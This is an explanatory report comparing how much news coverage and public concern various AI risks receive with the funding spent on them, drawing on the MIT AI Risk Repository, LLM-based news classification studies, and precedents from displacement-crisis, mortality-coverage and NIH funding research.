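# Comparing public attention to AI risks with the resources spent on them

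## What is being compared, and what would count as a gap

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm in many ways, from fraud and biased hiring to mass unemployment and, by some accounts, human extinction. The public and the press give far more attention to some of these risks than to others. The foundations, companies and governments that spend money on reducing them also favour some over others, and their priorities may differ from the public's. Comparing attention with spending requires a measure of each and a single list of risks to which both can be applied.

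Job loss is a typical example of the mismatch people have in mind. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 65% of Americans see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, while 33% see a high risk of human extinction. Philanthropists who fund "AI safety" mostly focus on catastrophic risks. The largest by far, Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to the field in 2025. Its current call for founders of new AI safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Most grants from another large donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, go to reducing existential risk from AI, meaning extinction or something comparably final. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* has a similar focus. The OpenAI Foundation plans to work on AI's economic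 effects, but in a separate programme from its safety work.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, though. Three weeks before the ABC figures came out, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Evidently, far more people agree when a poll asks about "concern" than when it asks about "high risk". Philanthropy is also only part of the spending. A labour ministry's retraining budget might well count as spending on job loss, but no list of AI safety funders would include it.

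### Four different quantities

*Salience* is how prominent a risk is in public attention. It has two forms, media salience (the amount of news coverage) and public concern (what people tell pollsters). These need separate measurement because editors and their readers may worry about different things.

*Resources* are the money, staff time and other effort that people put into reducing a risk. Looking only at money can mislead. For example, the funder Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. Staff time is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount divided among part-timers. Where nobody publishes spending or headcount, researchers use a *proxy*, something they can count instead, such as papers or laws.

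*Severity* is the harm a risk would cause multiplied by its probability. By this definition, a 1% chance of a million deaths is as severe as ten thousand certain deaths, though many people would not feel that the two are equal.

*Marginal benefit* is the harm that the next dollar or the next worker would prevent. It may not be highest for the most severe risk. For example, one risk might do $10 billion of harm a year and already have a large, well-paid field working on it, while another does $1 billion and has nobody. If another million dollars would prevent $2 million of harm in the first case and $20 million in the second, the money should go to the smaller problem. Because marginal benefit is so hard to observe, people often use *neglectedness*, meaning how few resources a problem already receives, as a clue to it. They reason that the first people to work on a problem make the easiest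 gains. Neglectedness is only a clue, since a problem may also receive few resources because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

Even experts' worries can differ from their severity ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th when every expert picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when experts rated severity only within their own fields. The paper suggests that salience influences experts too when they judge risks outside their field, or that they care about something the severity scale does not capture. In either case, a poll of worries, even among experts, is a poor substitute for an estimate of harm.

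### One list of risks

Public attention and resources can be compared only if both are sorted into the same categories. The best candidate is the domain taxonomy of the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), mainly because so many researchers already use it. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. They sorted these risks into the existing scheme that fitted best, then changed its categories until every risk had a place. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Their journal version, *The AI risk repository* (2026), covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, but the percentages below come from the earlier set of 65.

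| Domain | An example | Part of all risks listed | Documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | A diagnostic tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups | 15% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | A chatbot memorises personal data and leaks it | 12% | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | A user acts on a false answer and comes to harm | 4% | 46% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | A fraudster imitates a relative's voice to get money | 16% | 71% |
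| 5. Human-computer interaction | Someone becomes emotionally dependent on an AI companion | 7% | 49% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Automation removes jobs or makes them worse | 19% | 76% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | An AI system pursues goals that conflict with its users' goals | 26% | 75% |

Some borders between the domains differ from the ones a newspaper reader would draw. A headline writer might well use "misinformation" both for an AI system that spreads falsehoods by accident, which belongs to domain 3, and for a deliberate propaganda campaign, which belongs to domain 4.

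A more awkward problem is that the list sorts risks by kind, while many funders sort them by size. It has no entry for extinction or catastrophe. A catastrophe could begin with a weapon (domain 4) or a system that escapes human control (domain 7), but experts also see other routes. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 under business as usual. So while a news story about layoffs has an obvious place on the list, a grant for "catastrophic AI risk" has no obvious single place.

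The last column of figures gives *prevalence*, the proportion of documents that mention a domain. One document can mention several domains, so the column adds up to 455%. The column before it gives each domain's *share*, its part of a total, and adds up to 100% apart from rounding. The choice of column affects any comparison, because misinformation looks like a fairly common topic by prevalence and a tiny one by share, even though both figures come from the same documents.

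A *gap* is a risk's share of salience minus its share of resources. A risk with 20% of the news coverage and 5% of the money has a gap of plus 15 percentage points. Since each set of shares adds up to 100%, the gaps add up to zero. If one risk has a larger share of attention than of money, at least one other must have a larger share of money than of attention. Finding a few gaps is therefore unsurprising, though their size and which risks they affect could be informative. Gaps also don't measure total spending. If every funder doubled every grant, the gaps would stay the same, and the shares could match perfectly even if the world spent far too little on every risk.

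### Three questions that run together

Researchers can test whether attention matches spending by counting articles, poll responses and dollars, without judging which risk is worse. Testing whether spending matches severity requires an estimate of harm instead of data on news coverage. To judge whether more spending would do more good elsewhere, they need to know what the next dollar would achieve, which even perfect estimates of severity wouldn't show.

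*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) looks at two risks that get a good deal of public discussion: deskilling, where people lose abilities that they hand over to AI, and addiction to AI assistants. A keyword search of titles and abstracts from the leading AI conferences found 10 papers on threats to cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 published in 2025. Roughly 2,000 of the 18,000 dealt with AI safety, and 10 papers is equal to about 0.5% of that number.

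That is good evidence of a mismatch between public conversation and technical research, though keyword searches may miss papers that use other words. The paper's title calls the risks "overlooked", which is a judgement about where effort ought to go, and the mismatch alone doesn't establish it. One of the paper's explanations for the imbalance could count against that judgement: harms of this kind are hard to detect early and would take monitoring across many conversations, whereas researchers who work on toxic text already have datasets and tests. The count of ten doesn't show whether the next paper on deskilling would prevent less harm than the next paper on toxicity, because the problem is harder to study, or much more, because hardly anyone has tried.

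*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that speculative risks such as extinction divert policy attention and funding, and that the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avert a future apocalypse. This argument combines claims about attention, money and which harms are worse, and it assumes that attention to one risk takes attention away from another. Any of these could be true while the rest are false.

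### Who wants the answer

Funders mostly want to know about marginal benefit. *Expert Survey* (2025), a questionnaire on research priorities in AI reliability and security, told its respondents that the results would guide philanthropies and government agencies. It asked which technical challenges, "if tackled, would most reduce the risk of severe harm", and set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or $10 billion. Coefficient Giving describes its target as "the most important and neglected problems". Neither criterion includes public attention. For such funders, a gap between news coverage and their grants is at most a reason to re-examine the grants.

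Governments answer to voters, so they can use data on public attention as well as evidence of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compared 684 federal documents with expert ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to AI risks. Finance, healthcare and social assistance received comparatively little AI-specific attention, although experts rated them as relatively vulnerable. A department could check these sectors for missing rules, though general financial or medical law may already cover the risks. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats media reports as an incomplete measure of harm that can still give officials early warning of issues about to reach the policy agenda.

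*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaigner worried mainly about extinction might therefore sensibly talk about jobs. That would draw public attention to one risk for the sake of another, and would make it harder to infer the public's priorities from public debate.

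Journalists could use the comparison to find risks that get a lot of funding or worry experts but get little news coverage. Forecasters only want to know whether a burst of coverage this year predicts grants or laws next year. They need figures over time, but they don't have to judge whether the money is well spent.

### The nearest thing to an index

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an index that compares news coverage and public concern with money and staff for a full list of AI risks. The existing comparisons are partial, and most are from the past two years.

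Saeri and colleagues compared what 200 of the world's largest companies say in public about AI risks with expert ratings of severity. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination far more often (85%) than misalignment (15%), meaning AI that acts against human goals. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that malicious use made up over 22% of the harms in a database of real incidents, 17% of the risks researchers describe, and 4% of those developers list in their model documentation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) applied the MIT domains to news coverage and found that it focused more on socioeconomic and environmental risks and less on human-computer interaction.

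*Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by US state committees with research on human-computer interaction. None of the reports addressed AI pursuing its own goals, compared with 48% of the research. Exactly the same percentage of the Repository's 65 documents addressed it, so the comparison is probably with writing on AI risk in general, not just research on human-computer interaction. All of these studies measure some form of attention, or effort through a proxy, and none compares it with a budget.

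The MIT AI Risk Navigator comes closest to this comparison. Spencer Michaels built the web tool on a fellowship with funding from Coefficient Giving, and *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presented it in April. Users pick one of the 24 subdomains and see, side by side, the risks described in the literature, the recorded incidents and the governance documents that address them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the underlying data, now also lists expert assessments among the tool's contents and calls it a research prototype that may contain preliminary analyses.

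The datasets support only limited conclusions, as their makers acknowledge. The governance documents skew towards American sources. Each incident is assigned to one domain, even when it spans several. For example, a scam that relied on leaked personal data would count under either fraud or privacy, while a law that mentions both can count under both. Incident figures are therefore like shares of all incidents, and document figures are like the percentage of documents that cover each domain, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

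The Navigator has no data on news volume or funding, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists no project on either. Michaels and colleagues say each subdomain page offers "co-location rather than synthesis", and they leave readers to draw the connections themselves.

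## How other fields have compared attention, money and harm

Researchers in humanitarian aid, public health and pollution control have compared attention, money and harm for decades. Most of them could count the people harmed, which nobody can do for the full range of AI risks. Even so, their results often depended on choices of arithmetic that are easy to overlook.

### Neglected displacement crises

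The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), an aid organisation, publishes a yearly list of the ten most neglected displacement crises, which are those that have driven large numbers of people from their homes. The score it gives each crisis combines media coverage and funding. There is no similar index for AI risks.

The method in the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Neglected Displacement Crises Report* (2025) begins by screening out smaller crises. A country qualifies if it has produced or hosts at least 200,000 displaced people and scores 4 or 5 out of 5 on a standard index of humanitarian severity. NRC then measures three things:

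- **Funding coverage:** the money donors gave, divided by the money that UN-led appeals asked for.
- **Media attention:** the potential audience of online articles that contain the country's name and a word such as "displaced" or "asylum", divided by the number of displaced people.
- **Political will:** a score out of 30. NRC staff answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formal peace process exists, and rate each "yes" from 0 to 3 for effectiveness.

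NRC divides media coverage by the number of displaced people because it would expect coverage to be proportional to the size of a crisis if the media neglected none of them. *The World's Most Neglected Displacement Crises 2024* (Abu-Hanna, Wanless et al., 2025) reports fewer than 30,000 media mentions of Cameroon's crisis and almost half a million of Ukraine's, roughly a 17-fold difference. But Cameroon had about 1.6 million displaced people, including the refugees it hosts, while the UN refugee agency counted 8.8 million displaced Ukrainians. The difference per displaced person is therefore about threefold.

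NRC next puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

It takes the square root of the media figures before scaling them, because a few crises get far more coverage than the rest. Suppose three crises have 1, 25 and 100 potential readers per displaced person. The middle one would score 0.24 without the square root and 0.44 with it. Each country's final score is the plain average of its three scaled values, and the countries with the lowest averages are the most neglected.

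This scale is relative, so if every donor halved its giving, each country's funding coverage would halve but its scaled value would stay the same. This matters in practice because Abu-Hanna, Wanless and colleagues (2026) report in *The world's most neglected displacement crises* that average funding coverage for the listed crises fell from 54% to 25% in a decade.

Appeals are also an unreliable baseline for measuring funding. Abu-Hanna, Wanless and colleagues (2024), in *The World's Most Neglected Displacement Crises 2023*, concede that aid agencies sometimes ask for what they think they can get. In Mali, the official count of people in need fell from 8.8 million to 7.1 million in 2023, partly because a shortage of funds forced agencies to narrow their priorities. A shortage of money can thus reduce the measured need and make funding coverage look better than it is. In a more extreme case,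 donors met 11% of Honduras's appeal in 2025, and international planners then left the country out of their 2026 response, so it may have no appeal against which to measure funding.

NRC has revised the method twice in two years. In 2025 it added countries that host refugees while in severe crisis themselves, which brought Iran and Uganda into the report for the first time. It also replaced a qualitative judgement of political will with the 30-point score. It began pooling a country's appeals instead of averaging the percentage funded for each, so a small, well-funded appeal no longer offsets a large one that donors ignored.

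The 2026 change was bigger. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Neglected Displacement Crises Report* (2026) adds the total number of displaced people as a fourth criterion, with the same weight as the others. The text no longer divides media reach by that number, although a diagram in the report still does. According to the council's *DR Congo on world's most neglected displacement crises list* (2026), Cameroon dropped from 1st to 8th and the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from 8th to 2nd. Sudan, which was not in the previous top ten, came first.

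Some of this movement reflects real events, including steep aid cuts in 2025. But Sudan ranked first and Honduras sixth, even though Sudan received 38% of the money requested and scored 6 out of 30 for political will, while Honduras received 11% and scored 1. Both are in the lowest band for media coverage. Sudan almost certainly ranks higher because it has 13.3 million displaced people and Honduras has about 400,000. Putting Sudan first may well be right, but the score now combines the size of a crisis with the world's neglect of it, and the rank alone doesn't show which of the two put a country on the list.

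The averaging is a worse problem for comparing attention with money, because a crisis with plenty of coverage and hardly any money can get the same score as one with a middling amount of both. NRC designed the ranking to draw attention to crises that lack everything, and an average makes sense for that purpose. Finding a mismatch between coverage and funding requires scoring them separately and subtracting one score from the other.

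### Deaths and headlines

Studies of mortality compare news coverage with what kills people, without considering money. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic made this comparison by hand in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), using one newspaper from Oregon and one from Massachusetts. Disease killed about a hundred times as many people as homicide, yet the newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease.

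Owen Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 using digital archives. They took death figures from US government statistics, according to the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019). For news coverage, they used the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* from 1999 to 2016, according to Public Health Post's *Death Watch*. Terrorism and homicide again had a far larger share of coverage than of deaths, while cancer, diabetes and heart disease had a far smaller share.

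The research publisher Our World in Data has since redone the analysis with its own data. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) covers 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023, and three outlets: the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. The formula is simple:

representation ratio = share of articles ÷ share of deaths

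Heart disease and cancer together caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism the ratio was over 18,000.

That last number is somewhat doubtful because it rests on only 16 deaths. Another 16 deaths with the same coverage would have cut the ratio to about 9,000. The article count and the death count also cover different places. Acisu (2025), in a methodology document with the same title, explains that the article count includes terrorism in conflicts. A report on an attack abroad can therefore count as coverage, but the death count includes only people who died in the United States.

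Subtracting each cause's share of deaths from its share of coverage, instead of dividing, ranks homicide above terrorism. The published ratios imply that terrorism took up about 12% of the *New York Times* coverage and homicide about 40%. Each caused less than 1% of the deaths, so the gap for homicide is much larger in percentage points, even though terrorism's ratio is hundreds of times higher. Ratios are largest and least reliable when the denominator, here the share of deaths, is tiny.

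The article counts have held up better. Acisu counted an article only if it mentioned a cause more than once, which removed many obituaries and passing references. This rule often cut the number of articles by half or more. COVID-19's count fell the most, because so many stories mentioned the pandemic only as background. The overall pattern remained, and it also appeared in a rerun on more than 200 American news sources. However, the first version of the death figures counted drug overdoses both separately and as accidents. Correcting this lowered accidents' share of deaths from 9.5% to 7.8%.

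These comparisons don't establish how much coverage each cause should get. Our World in Data doesn't expect coverage to match deaths. It points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a newspaper could print the same headline every morning. A ratio of 1 is a convenient reference point, but nobody in this debate seems to defend it as an ideal.

### Research money and the burden of disease

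The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research, and people have long argued about how it divides its money among diseases. Johnson (1998) described the dispute for Congress in *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting*. The NIH said it followed scientific opportunity, while critics said it followed politics.

In 1999, Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared NIH spending on 29 conditions with six measures of disease burden (reported in Bioprocess Online's *Funding Priorities Under Scrutiny*, 1999). Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) predicted funding best, explaining 39% of the variation. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, through either early death or living with an illness, with worse illnesses counting for more. The number of new cases and the number of people living with a disease had no relationship with funding.

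Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the study with 2006 spending and found that the figure had fallen to 33%. Their data show how much the choice of measure matters. The last two columns below come from dividing their funding figures by their counts of deaths and DALYs.

| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 | Dollars per death | Dollars per DALY |
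|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902 million | 207,000 | 4,980 |
| Depression | $335 million | 335,000 | 73 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | $398 million | 750 | 131 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67 million | 510 | 41 |

Depression gets more funding per death than AIDS, but AIDS gets almost 70 times as much per disability-adjusted life year (DALY). This is because depression causes a lot of disability but, in these statistics, only about 1,000 deaths a year. It ranks 1st of the 29 conditions for DALYs and joint 24th for deaths. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between them means deciding how bad it is to live with depression compared with dying.

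Gillum and colleagues fitted a line that predicts funding from DALYs, with both on a logarithmic scale, instead of simply dividing one by the other. They measured how overfunded or underfunded each disease was by its distance from the line. AIDS funding was $2.5 billion above the line and depression funding was $719 million below it. The line shows what the NIH typically spends on a disease with a given burden, not necessarily what it should spend. It predicts more funding per DALY for diseases with smaller burdens, because doubling the DALYs raises predicted funding by only 37%. In another version of the model, which adjusted for hospital use and required funding to be proportional to DALYs, perinatal conditions went from $297 million overfunded to $194 million underfunded.

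They also included measures of attention in the analysis. On their own, newspaper articles explained 14% of the variation in funding, television news 17%, and the revenue of charities for each disease 24%. When the researchers combined the measures, only charity revenue explained any variation that DALYs didn't, and together the two explained 41%. This is weak evidence that organised advocates influence funding more than headlines do, because the study covered only 29 diseases, and coverage, charity revenue and burden were all related to one another.

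Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found a much weaker relationship in much the same data. They compared each disease's percentage of funding with its percentage of burden, without logarithms, for 27 of the conditions, using the earlier studies' figures and data up to 2019. For the 2006 spending, DALYs explained less than 2% of the variation, where Gillum and colleagues had found 33%. Much of the difference is probably due to AIDS, which combines very high funding with a fairly low burden. Logarithms reduce the influence of such an extreme case. When Carter and Gevorkian removed AIDS, DALYs explained 13% on average across the years.

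They also traced a recent decline in the match to a single decision in 2016, when the US government sharply increased funding for Alzheimer's research although the disease's share of the burden had not changed. Some researchers then added references to Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it. A funding category can therefore grow partly because applicants relabel their work.

The funding figures also have older problems. In 2006 the NIH could count one project under several diseases, and more than half of its budget went to basic science that is hard to assign to any disease. Drug and biotechnology companies spent 1.6 times as much as the NIH, with almost no breakdown by disease. Researchers still use the method. In January 2026, Park, Woolhiser and colleagues applied it to skin diseases in *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health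 Funding*.

### When nobody could count the harm

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a problem more like the one AI poses. In the 1980s it was responsible for hazards as different as toxic waste and damage to the ozone layer, and no single statistic covered them all. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), the agency asked about 75 of its managers and specialists to rank 31 environmental problems using their judgement and whatever data they had.

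They made four separate rankings, for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as property damage, and did not try to merge them. They assumed that existing controls would stay in place, so a problem that regulators had largely solved would rank low even if it would be very dangerous without the regulations.

The agency then compared these rankings with opinion polls and with its own programmes. The experts put indoor radon, indoor air pollution, global warming and the ozone layer among the higher risks, but the EPA was doing relatively little about them. It put much more effort into hazardous waste sites, which greatly worried the public but which the experts ranked lower. Overall, the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its experts' estimates. This is to be expected, because the agency's duties come from laws that elected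 politicians wrote.

This is the only one of the four precedents that compared public concern, official effort and expert judgement, but it is also the least exact. It compared effort only in broad terms, and its 31 problems followed the agency's own programmes, so some of them overlapped. The rankings don't measure the gaps between problems, so the first could be twice as bad as the second or a hundred times as bad. The experts also left out how much each problem would cost to fix, so their rankings couldn't show where more money would do the most good.

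### The missing denominator

Fraud, wrongful arrests and layoffs involving AI leave records, though patchy ones. But nobody is known to have died because an AI system escaped human control. With zero deaths, Our World in Data's formula would divide by zero, and a single article about human extinction would count as infinitely too much coverage. This result is absurd because the formula uses past deaths to judge a future risk.

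The obvious replacement is severity, which takes probability into account, so forecasters who put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and at 0.01% would disagree a hundredfold about how much coverage it deserves. Mortality researchers can settle most of their disputes by looking up a death rate. For a catastrophe that has never happened, researchers have to use expert estimates instead, as the EPA did.

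Anyone using such estimates should state, as the EPA does, whether they assume existing precautions. Deaths from terrorism may be low partly because governments spend so much on preventing attacks, and dividing that spending by the remaining deaths would make successful prevention look wasteful. The same could happen with an AI risk that developers already work hard to control.

AI also has no equivalent of a UN appeal. Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitment to AI safety is known, but there is no agreed estimate of what an adequate response would cost, so the commitment can't be expressed as a percentage of need. Even an official estimate might not be much help, since agencies adjust their appeals to the money available.

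Researchers can still calculate the gap between attention and money without counting victims. But without that count, the data alone can't show whether the share of attention or the share of money is closer to what the risk deserves.

The precedents also suggest that subtracting shares is safer than dividing them. Some AI risks will have a share of funding close to zero, and a ratio would make these look as extreme as terrorism does in the mortality data. Fitting a line, as the NIH studies did, requires many categories. Even with 29 diseases, the result depended heavily on AIDS, and the MIT taxonomy has only seven domains, or 24 subdomains if the data are detailed enough to fill them.

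Two of the checks would be easy to apply to AI. Acisu counts an article only if it mentions a topic more than once, which should help exclude stories that bring up extinction or job loss in passing. Carter and Gevorkian remove one disease at a time to see whether the answer changes. For AI, it would make sense to remove funders one at a time too, because a single donor as large as Coefficient Giving could determine the result.

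AI risks will be harder to sort into categories than the countries and causes of death these researchers compared. Countries have borders and causes of death have official codes, yet Our World in Data still counted overdoses twice. A single AI grant might cover cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, and there is no standard rule for dividing the money among them.

Using real counts for the AI risks that have them and expert estimates for the rest could distort comparisons between the risks. The counts would cover only harm that has already happened and been reported, while the estimates would cover harm that may never happen. If the harm from loss of control then came out a hundred times larger or smaller than the harm from fraud, much of that gap could come from the difference in method.

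## Measuring how much news coverage each AI risk gets

News articles about AI are hard to sort by risk because there are too many to read and the risk is explicit in few of them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI alone in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. Researchers therefore use language models to sort the articles and check the results against human readers' judgments on a small sample.

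### From links to percentages

The best available count of news coverage for the risks on the MIT list comes from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos released in July 2025. It covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

To choose search terms, the researchers listed the most frequent phrases in *New York Times* articles about AI and picked 31 by hand. They took nine more from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The 40 terms include "ChatGPT" and "predictive policing", but also "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which must match some stories unrelated to AI.

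They ran the terms through GDELT, a free database that monitors online news around the world, for January 2022 to October 2024. It returned 921,057 links. To get rid of press releases and aggregators, they kept only outlets on a list from Media Cloud, an open archive of online news, which left 178,172 links. Their software could read 31,252 of those articles, or 17.5%. The other links led to paywalls, sign-up pages or missing articles.

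GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, then did three jobs:

1. It decided whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad. It found one in 20,935 articles.
2. It summarised every negative effect in a sentence. This produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles.
3. It put each harm into one of the seven MIT domains, or into "other" if none fitted.

An article counts once for each domain in which it reports at least one harm. The American part of the sample has 7,983 articles. The last column of the table below shows each domain's count divided by the total for all seven domains, 12,128.

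| Domain | US articles | Prevalence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 2,982 | 37.4% | 24.6% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 2,484 | 31.1% | 20.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 1,616 | 20.2% | 13.3% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 1,604 | 20.1% | 13.2% |
| Misinformation | 1,560 | 19.5% | 12.9% |
| Privacy and security | 1,151 | 14.4% | 9.5% |
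| Human-computer interaction | 731 | 9.2% | 6.0% |

These are percentages of the articles that report some harm from AI. Across the six countries, about 60% of the readable articles reported none.

Discrimination, AI system safety and misinformation are practically tied. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of nearly one percentage point, and this sample isn't random. The order also varies by country. Socioeconomic harms come first in the United States and South Africa, and malicious use in the other four countries. Some of these differences may come from which newspapers were sampled, since 190 of Israel's 266 articles came from the *Jerusalem Post*.

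### How accurate the sorting is

To test the third job, the researchers sorted 300 harms themselves and compared the results with GPT-4o's. The model got an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 combines *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the proportion of the model's labels for a category that the researchers agreed with, and recall is the proportion of the researchers' labels for that category that the model also gave.

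F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score of 0.90 is the average for the seven domains. AI system safety scored 1.00 and human-computer interaction only 0.76.

An F1 score doesn't show whether a model finds too many cases or too few. Suppose GPT-4o never wrongly labelled a harm as human-computer interaction but missed 39% of the real cases. Its F1 would be 0.76, and the true American prevalence would be about 15% instead of the measured 9.2%. If it instead caught every real case but 39% of its labels were wrong, the F1 would be the same and the true prevalence would be under 6%. Both calculations assume that errors on harms carry over directly to articles. Human-computer interaction, the lowest-ranked domain, might therefore rank above privacy and security, which is at 14.4%.

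The earlier steps also introduce errors. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at identifying articles that describe an effect of AI, and its summaries were accurate for 48 of the 50 articles that the researchers checked. These errors would distort the comparison between risks only if they affected some risks more than others, and nobody has tested whether they do.

Another method gave very different results for the same list. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both an AI word and a risk word. Shen sorted them with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. The model produced 18 topics, and she kept 14. She then compared each topic's main words with the MIT definitions and discarded the weaker matches.

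Discrimination, human-computer interaction and AI system safety received no weight. But the newspaper did cover AI system safety, since one article in the sample reports a "Godfather of AI" worrying about human extinction, so a zero from a topic model is weak evidence that the press ignored a risk. Misinformation got all its weight from one topic about elections, politics and regulation, and many of its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Shen interprets the misinformation measure largely as a measure of news about AI policy.

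### Extinction and the environment counted separately

The MIT domains are too broad for some questions. The AI system safety domain covers both human extinction and chatbot mistakes, and another covers both environmental damage and job loss.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), separates them. The researchers used nearly the same search terms and period for 27 countries and found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. They took their categories from government and company policies and added 16 for harms in the news that the policies didn't cover. GPT-4o chose among more than 30 labels, which the researchers then merged into 12 broader categories.

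The model did much worse at this, with an average F1 of 0.60 against human coding of 1,060 harms. The researchers judged 155 of its labels to be plainly wrong and reported results only for the six categories with a recall of at least 0.70.

| Category | Prevalence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
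| Cognitive risks | 14.2% | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Content safety risks | 8.29% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Existential risks | 7.24% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Environmental risks | 1.86% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Societal risks come first partly because the category is so wide, taking in job losses, election deepfakes and damage to journalism.

In the first five rows, recall is higher than precision, so GPT-4o used those labels more often than the human coders did. It labelled about 48 harms as existential, compared with the human coders' 38. Correcting for that would lower the prevalence of existential risks from 7.2% to about 5.7%. One cause of the overuse is that the human coders found no real harm in 97 of the 1,060 summaries. GPT-4o recognised only about five of those and spread the rest across the other categories.

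The perfect score for environmental risks is based on 18 examples. A model that missed one case in ten would still get all 18 right about 15% of the time.

Even with these errors, the paper helps to interpret the American figures. In North America, 6.7% of articles mentioned existential risks, while 20.1% of American articles mentioned AI system safety. The two lists of risks don't match exactly, but most coverage in MIT's AI system safety domain is probably about unreliable products rather than existential risks.

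### What the counts miss

The readable articles probably differ from the more than 80% of links that were lost, so the loss probably skews the results. Seven business outlets (Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider, CNBC, Benzinga, Fox Business and Quartz) supplied 39% of the American articles in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. Business reporters write a lot about jobs, markets and competition, so socioeconomic harms may lead partly because the software could access these sites.

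In the paper's data, socioeconomic harms appeared in 40% of articles from right-of-centre American outlets but only 26% of articles from outlets further right. This gap may mostly reflect the difference between business news and political commentary, rather than a political divide. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied nearly all of the right-of-centre articles, while the largest sources further right were the commentary sites Hot Air and NewsBusters.

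Outlets with different political slants also cover different stories within the same category. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets covered the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Both stories count as discrimination, but a grant to prevent wrongful arrests would address only the second.

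Both samples contain only English-language articles. About 1% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues could read for the 27-country study came from China, and none came from Latin America. Coverage in other languages can be very different. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no coverage presenting AI as a risk.

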